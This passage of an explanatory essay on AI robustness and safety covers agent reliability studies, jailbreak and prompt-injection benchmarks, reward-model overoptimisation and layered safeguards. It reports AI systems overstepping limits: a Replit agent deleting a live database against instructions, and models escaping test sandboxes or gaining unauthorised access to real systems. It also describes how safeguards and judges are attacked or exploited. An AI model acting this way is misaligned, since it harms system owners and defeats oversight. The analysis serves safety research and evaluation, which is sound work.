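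Alarms also provide data about a model's weak points. Yang and Wang's design records the input, the wrong output and the broken rule, so that developers can retrain the model or correct the rule. These records cover only the failures that the monitor detected, so developers need another source, such as incident reports or independent checks of a random sample, to find the rest.

### What Article 15 asks for

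European law leaves most of these design choices to companies. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They can use redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, so such plans are optional. Article 15 doesn't mention abstention or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

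The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It also requires security measures that, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity.

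Article 15 does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the following dates:

| Date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use before the relevant date above |

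Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Without such a change, a company could keep selling a system for years without an adequate fallback.

The amendment also takes machinery out of the Act's main regime for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Cars were already outside the main regime, so Article 15 doesn't directly govern a robotaxi's driving software.

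Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it covers quality management. The others are still being developed, so companies have no such standard for judging how many failures a monitor may miss or how quickly a fallback must work.

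## Do more capable models become more robust?

More capable language models handle broken tools and changed data formats better. They are only slightly more consistent when a user rewords a request, and larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones across repeated attempts. General capability is a poor predictor of robustness to deliberate attack, because much of the difference between leading models seems to come from the safeguards their developers add. Older evidence was also mixed. More accurate image classifiers usually did better on photographs from a different distribution than their training data, but Go programs far stronger than any human still lost to weak programs built to exploit them.

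### Testing agents under ordinary variation

An agent can do well in tests and still fail badly in real use. In one well-known case, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents were becoming more reliable as models became more capable. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

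The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps, and people answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

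Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its answers, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

- Rewording. A language model wrote five versions of each instruction that kept the meaning but had the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
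- Faults. A program interfered with 20% of the agent's calls to its tools, mostly by imitating timeouts, server errors and rate limits.
- Changed formats. The tools returned the same information in a different form, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or under renamed fields.

For each disturbance they calculated a robustness ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under the disturbance / ordinary accuracy, 1)

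An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% has a ratio of 0.8, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. Like the similar score that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe, the ratio can make a consistently poor agent look good, so it is only useful alongside accuracy.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, then

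consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on four. Agent B succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A's owner can find the four tasks it fails and give them to a person, but B's owner can't do the same because B is unreliable on every task.

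### What improved and what didn't

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over about two years of releases. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates, rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks may make steady behaviour easier because the tasks are more structured, but don't rule out other causes.

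Consistency was low for every model. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways, some of which work less well than others.

Most models handled faults and changed formats well, with ratios close to 1. However, the fault test was milder than it sounds. After each fault, the procedure allowed up to three attempts at recovery, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of all calls that failed for good was therefore about

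0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

At that rate, an agent making 20 calls would have about a two in three chance of meeting no lasting failure. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only some of what agents meet in practice. For example, they did not test a move to a new database structure.

Rewording caused more trouble, and models differed widely. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. An airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm. An agent on the open web that misreads a question slightly may begin a completely different search, and its later steps then build on the mistake. The latest models handled rewording modestly better, but oddly, a model can recover from a server error and then mishandle a casually typed request. GPT-5.2 showed a related weakness when changed details misled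 it in the competition mathematics problems, although there the correct answer changed too.

Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, Claude models especially, although the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. But calibration doesn't show which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't use that confidence to tell which 30% will fail. On GAIA, newer models were not clearly better at telling likely successes from likely failures, and some of the latest were worse.

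Newer models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of their overall score so that a good average can't hide them.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. The study covers two sets of tasks, each with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a different scaffold might change the results. A language model judged the rule violations and could be wrong. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in products that leave it on. The choice of measures is also partly a matter of judgement, since an agent for brainstorming, for example, should not give the same answer every time. The study uses only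 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, so each counts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

Routine comparisons of models are starting to include tests of this kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, includes one in its Decision Index. The test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options, and whether it remains consistent when the question is negated.

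### Would enough capability make reliability automatic?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and full confidence in its answers is always justified. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve.

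Their formula shows how accurate a model must be to guarantee a given level of consistency. At accuracy a, consistency is lowest, at (2a − 1)², when every task has the same chance of success. The possible range is as follows:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

Accuracy sets a lower limit on consistency but not on robustness. At 99% accuracy, a buyer hardly needs to measure consistency separately, but at 90% they still do. Robustness needs its own measurement even at 100%, because a model could answer every question in a test correctly and fail on all of them when they are reworded. The case for separate measurement is therefore stronger for robustness than for consistency, and stronger still when someone chooses inputs to make the model fail.

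### The price of a jailbreak

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. In July 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested four leading models to compare how well these safeguards hold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many universal jailbreaks they found for each model. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least three-quarters of the test requests in one area of harm. The areas were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

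The team built its attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which allow more than 100 million combinations. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker on the team had put together. An attack had to pass two smaller trials before the team ran it on all 72 requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
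|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The average number of tries an attacker needs is roughly the inverse of the success rate. If 63 of 1,000 random attacks work, an attacker needs about 16 tries on average to find one. If 18 work, it takes about 56. When none works, testers can only give a lower limit on the number of tries. By the 3/n rule, the success rate could still be up to 0.3% after 1,000 failed attacks, so an attacker might need as few as about 330 tries on average. The full calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

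All four were their developers' flagship models, but the costs differ more than a hundredfold. Newer versions didn't reliably do better. The expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other areas Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI had already withstood all 1,500 attacks. On this evidence, a model's developer mattered more than its generation.

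### Why a high price is not security

FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is vulnerable to known attacks that other companies already block, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

The test's most important limitation is that it leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. Fixed attacks made many published defences for image classifiers look stronger than they were, and real attackers can adapt. The three-quarters threshold for a successful attack is also high. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not count, although someone with a single request needs only one useful answer.

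The automatic scoring probably undercounted jailbreaks. When people checked 600 results, they found that it had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. Timm and colleagues don't expect this to change the ranking.

The dollar figures are more useful as a relative measure of difficulty than as an estimate of what a particular attacker would spend. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so a beginner would have to spend more. The expert attacks suggest that a skilled person could spend much less. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones.

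The test also did not show whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research had found a "jailbreak tax", meaning that models give worse answers after a jailbreak than they otherwise could. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable. If that holds, a more capable model with equally strong safeguards is more dangerous, because each successful attack gives the attacker better help.

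Strong safeguards on one model protect the public only if other models have good safeguards too. As FAR.AI noted in its announcement, an attacker refused by one model can try another. The difficulty of getting dangerous help therefore depends largely on the capable model that is easiest to break.

### Longer conversations and unnecessary refusals

Many safety tests send a model one message and record whether it refuses. In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), two Cisco researchers tested models with both single messages and multi-turn conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently and exposed different failures. Conley and Chang also cite analyses that link better results on single-message tests more to general capability than to progress in safety. A more capable model may recognise an obviously harmful question more easily but be no better at resisting repeated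 attempts over a conversation.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, ran in spring 2026. Its investigators tried to get four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to assist with violent acts and attacks on critical infrastructure. Each chatbot refused at first, but within 12 hours on each service, the investigators had obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

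This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that two developers' models withstood every attack. The investigators could change course during a conversation and needed to get only some usable information, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks and counted one as successful only if it worked on most requests in an area. The two tests also covered different kinds of harm. Together they suggest that strong safeguards can stop low-effort, reusable attacks and still fail against a patient person.

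A developer can make a model look more robust by having it refuse more requests, and a price per jailbreak doesn't measure whether the model also refuses harmless ones, such as a chemistry teacher's question about storing solvents safely. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, published on 1 December, that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. One of the index's five tests checks whether refusals hold under common kinds of attack.

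Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one-third. A model that refuses everything scores 67%, and one that answers everything scores 33%. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores about 92%. The index leaves out harms where the right response is a matter of judgement and, for now, the more sophisticated attacks. It is a reasonable way to compare everyday behaviour, but a high score is weaker evidence of security than a search for jailbreaks by skilled attackers.

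### Agents that read hostile text

To resist prompt injection, an agent has to recognise that an instruction planted in a web page or email didn't come from the user. Refusing obviously harmful requests is not enough, since the planted instruction may look quite ordinary.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, held a three-week contest in which 464 people tried prompt injections on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

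Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Capability and robustness were only weakly related across the models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack despite being highly capable. Some attack strategies worked in about half of the scenarios and on models from several developers, so the weakness can't lie only in the details of one company's training.

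More recent results are less reassuring than these low percentages. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight current models as workplace agents in 147 scenarios with attacks, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, a company with a commercial interest in AI safety testing. Their study also used different scenarios from the contest's and measured failure differently. The contest's rate is a share of attempts, many of them by people still experimenting, while the newer rate is a share of scenarios. An agent can resist nearly every attempt and still fail in most scenarios if attackers keep trying.

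### Low rates and many attempts

An earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong prompt injections. The last column below shows the results expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Attacker succeeds at least once | If attempts were independent |
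|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

With 100 attempts, the attacker succeeded against even the best-protected model in that comparison in more than half of cases, but failed in more than a third. This success rate was much lower than it would have been if the attempts were independent, probably because the model was vulnerable in some situations and robust in others. A developer who knows only the success rate for a single attempt therefore can't tell how well a model will resist a persistent attacker.

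This also applies to the newest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

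Attacks on the easiest model to break in that contest succeeded nearly 40 times as often per attempt as attacks on the hardest. Yet even at the hardest model's rate of 0.3%, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is lower if failures cluster as they did for Claude Opus 4.5, but an attacker can easily make 1,000 attempts with software. Limiting repeated attempts and suspending suspicious accounts therefore matter as well as the model's own resistance.

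### Where the differences come from

Size alone seems to help only modestly against attack. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2024) compared language models of many sizes and found that, without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the researchers trained the models on attacks, the larger ones benefited more. Size appears to help more directly with ordinary disturbances, since Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust and better calibrated, though not more consistent.

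Longer reasoning can also help. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them use more computation for this. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had not been trained against those attacks. A model with more time can compare a suspicious instruction with what the user asked for. There were exceptions, particularly when the rules were ambiguous, because longer reasoning doesn't settle what an unclear rule means.

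In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but they point out that the earlier result assumes the attacker can't see the reasoning. If the attacker can, harmful details in an intermediate step are as useful to them as those in the final answer, and longer reasoning is more likely to contain such details. If each step had a 1% chance of containing something harmful, at least one harmful detail would appear about 10% of the time in ten steps and 63% of the time in 100. In their experiments, models with visible reasoning became less robust as the reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that an agent may use tools while still reasoning.

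Reasoning helps agents under ordinary conditions less than it first appears to. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy, and they were not significantly more consistent on the airline tasks.

The largest differences in resistance to jailbreaks probably come from layered safeguards. A developer can train the model to refuse, then add separate programs that check the user's request, the model's reasoning or internal activity, and the finished answer. An attack has to get past all of them at once. If 6.3% of random attacks get past one layer, as with Grok 4.5, and a model has three independent layers of that strength, the share that gets through is

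0.063 × 0.063 × 0.063 ≈ 0.025%

That means one attack in 4,000 succeeds, so a test of 1,000 attacks would find no successes about 78% of the time. Several mediocre layers could therefore look like a complete defence in a test of this size. The protection is weaker still if the same disguise gets past more than one layer.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on such layers, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They did not test the models with individual layers switched off, so each layer's contribution is uncertain. But their explanation fits the evidence better than general capability does, because it accounts for both the gap between flagship models and the similar results of successive models from the same developer.

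Safety layers outside the model, such as filters, apply only when people use it through the developer's service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without them. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without safety filters and closed models through their developers' services, as a motivated attacker would find them. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as agents. Part of any such gap may come from the missing layers rather than weaker models. Developers of open-weight models have to build resistance to attack into the parameters, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove it.

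## Is robustness necessary for safety?

A system is safe for a given use if the risk of serious harm from that use stays acceptably low. Every leading language model has weaknesses that attackers can exploit, yet people use these models daily, mostly without serious harm. There are three reasons to think safety still requires robustness: systems meet conditions nobody tested, people search for rare faults, and training can exploit faults even without an attacker.

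### Conditions nobody tested

A safety claim covers all the conditions in which people will use a system, while tests cover only some of them. Pan and colleagues argue that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence about the exact configuration in use. A change to the model, its data or its tools can invalidate the old evidence, as Waymo's software update did for evidence about school buses.

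Suppose that 98% of a system's uses resemble its tests, and that the tests show serious harm in at most one such use in a million. Nobody knows the rate u in the other 2%. Then

overall rate of harm ≤ 0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × u

If u, the rate of harm in untested uses, is one in 1,000, those uses cause about 95% of the harm. To keep the overall rate below one in 100,000, the developer would have to show that u is below about one in 2,200, or stop people from using the system in nearly all of the untested conditions, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

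The second option leaves the model as fragile as before. Harm outside the tested conditions therefore still has to be prevented, but something other than the model can prevent it. The model also doesn't have to get every answer right. Pan and colleagues count a system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person.

### Faults that people look for

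A failure rate measured in ordinary use predicts future failures only if nobody is choosing inputs to trigger them. Suppose one request in ten million makes a model give dangerous help, and the service handles a million requests a day. Ordinary use would then produce about one failure every ten days. A rarer fault takes longer to find, but once someone has a wording that reliably triggers it, they can send it 1,000 times in an afternoon and post it online.

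This argument applies only if someone has a motive to attack the model, access to it and enough attempts. A model that predicts wear in a factory's own pumps may never face such an attacker. How much resistance a public chatbot needs depends on what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. A jailbreak that costs $58 to find will attract people who wouldn't spend $14,000, though a determined group might pay either amount.

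A capable agent can find a weak barrier even when no person is trying to break it, because an agent that tries many routes to a goal also tests the barriers in its way. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from several leading companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task.

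### Faults that training finds

Developers can't write a formula for what makes a language model's answer good, so many train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them.

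Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model's answers are optimised further against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores the large model gave them.

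They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Under both methods the true score rose, reached a peak and then fell, even though the judge's score went on rising. The curves were

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

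reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants α and β depend on the judge, and α determines the early gains while β determines the later losses. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and sets the original model's average score to zero.

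| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the answer the judge scores highest out of 60,000 is typically worse than the one it scores highest out of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

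Ordinary inaccuracy in the judge doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves. Then

expected true gain = judge's gain × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as the quality, the true gain is half the gain in the judge's score, but it never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data, a distribution shift that optimisation itself creates. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

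Larger judges had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness, and judges trained on more data also held up better. A larger language model didn't exploit the judge more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes. The models were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

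*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate judge. Researchers are still working out how the losses depend on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no clear formula for this.

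Developers can limit the damage by stopping early or by retraining the judge on the model's new answers. Suppose they divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and use a fresh judge for each, with the same constants every time. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total under reinforcement learning is

true score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. If the rounds are not that short, a judge has to be robust only to the answers the model can reach before the next retraining. The same should hold for a monitor or a misuse filter if developers train a model against its verdicts.

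### Safe systems with fragile parts

A fragile model can be harmless where its errors can do little damage. For example, a parcel depot might use a model to read handwritten postcodes and choose one of 40 chutes. Odd handwriting would easily cause errors. But the model only reads postcodes and can only open a chute, a driver checks the address before delivery, and the depot can send a misplaced parcel back. Someone who deliberately writes a confusing postcode would mostly delay their own parcel.

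The same model becomes dangerous if the depot lets it reroute lorries, issue refunds and work without a driver's check. Its error rate hasn't changed, but each error can now do more harm and is harder to catch. Human review also becomes impractical at some scale. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, reviewing them all at one minute per check would require about 83 hours of work a day.

Limits on a model's abilities protect people in a similar way, even when nobody imposed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk that the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, using claims about the models' hidden abilities, their likely aims and the company's means of containing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"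 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't remove anything. The finding supports the counterargument, since risk can be low without strong evidence that the models behave well in all conditions.

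### When limited capability stops protecting people

A simple model of the risk multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

chance of harm = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the model is able to succeed × chance that safeguards miss it

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a harmful attempt, a 0.1% chance that the model would succeed at it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would miss it. The chance of harm is then five in a million. If a more capable model would succeed half the time, the chance rises to one in 400. To bring it back to five in a million, the safeguards could miss only one attempt in 1,000, instead of half.

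In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and the best public models have reached 27 hours. If the easiest catastrophic project would take such a person 430 hours, models would reach that length after four more doublings, or about 14 months on the same trend. Real projects may involve obstacles that software tasks don't, and the trend could change. But the researchers also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a developer may not know when models become capable enough to complete such a project.

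The margin already shows signs of narrowing. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026, the company rated it "low". These labels are judgements, so the change is only weak evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

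### Layers with the same blind spot

As models become more capable, developers can add more layers of defence. If each of three layers misses 10% of failures independently of the others, one failure in a thousand gets through. If all three miss the same failures, one in ten gets through.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose no layer can detect a share s of failures, and the layers work independently on the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, so it misses a share m = (0.1 − s)/(1 − s) of the detectable failures. With three layers,

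share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × m³

The table compares three layers with six.

| Failures no layer can detect | Three layers let through | Six layers let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three layers share a blind spot of just 1%, they do about ten times worse than independent layers would, and adding three more hardly helps. An attacker who finds the blind spot can send every request through it.

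Combining different kinds of safeguards therefore protects a system better than adding more copies of one kind. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as one would restrict an untrusted account, with separate checks that the agent can't waive. For example, a fixed limit on payments works even when every model in the system is wrong about the situation.

A single mistake can defeat several layers of protection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The models' instructions described a simulation, and the models might have held back if they had known the targets were real. The filters that protect released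 models might also have blocked the attacks, but testers normally leave them off in such tests. Describing the test as a simulation and leaving the filters off were reasonable only if the network was closed.

The search for such incidents had gaps too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The second search was far more thorough, but Claude was checking the work of Claude models and may share some of their blind spots.

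### Safeguards as a condition of release

The strength of safeguards now affects when Anthropic releases a model. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. According to CyberScoop, he wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

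Releasing a model publicly lets anyone search for jailbreaks, so its filters must withstand deliberate attack. Inside the company there are far fewer potential attackers, but an agent can still act wrongly on important systems, so monitoring matters before any release.

In the same announcement, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also proposed a broader rule, which would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This rule follows the arithmetic above, in which safeguards have to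 improve as capability does.

For now, the pause is one company's choice. It shows that weak filters can hold back a product, but a competitor could soon release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company can also change its mind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the criticism that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitments to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility.

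### What must be robust, to what, and when

Safety requires the whole system to be robust, including the filters, permissions and people around the model. The rate of serious harm must stay below a stated limit under all the conditions the system is likely to meet. These include deliberate attack, if anyone has the motive and access to attempt it, and the system's own search for ways around its restrictions, if it is capable of searching for them. This requirement applies as soon as the system could do serious harm that nobody could undo in time, which for an agent may be during internal testing.

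Each model in the system has to be robust only to disturbances whose effects the other parts wouldn't contain. The postcode reader therefore needs almost no robustness of its own. A learned judge has to withstand the answers that a model trained against it can learn to produce before the judge is next updated. A misuse filter on a public model with dangerous knowledge has to withstand adaptive attacks from the first day of release. An open-weight model has to be safe without such a filter before its weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

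## Why is robustness not enough for safety?

A system can do exactly what its designers specified, every time, and still cause an accident. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that engineers often confuse reliability with safety. A system is reliable if it meets its requirements and safe if it avoids accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

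The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how this can happen without any part breaking. Unfolding the landing legs during the descent produced brief false signals, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so their software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the fault lay in how the requirements fitted together.

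### When skill carries over but the goal doesn't

Learned systems have a problem that the lander didn't, because nobody writes their goals down. Developers reward behaviour, and several goals may fit the behaviour they reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model competently pursues the unintended goal in new conditions.

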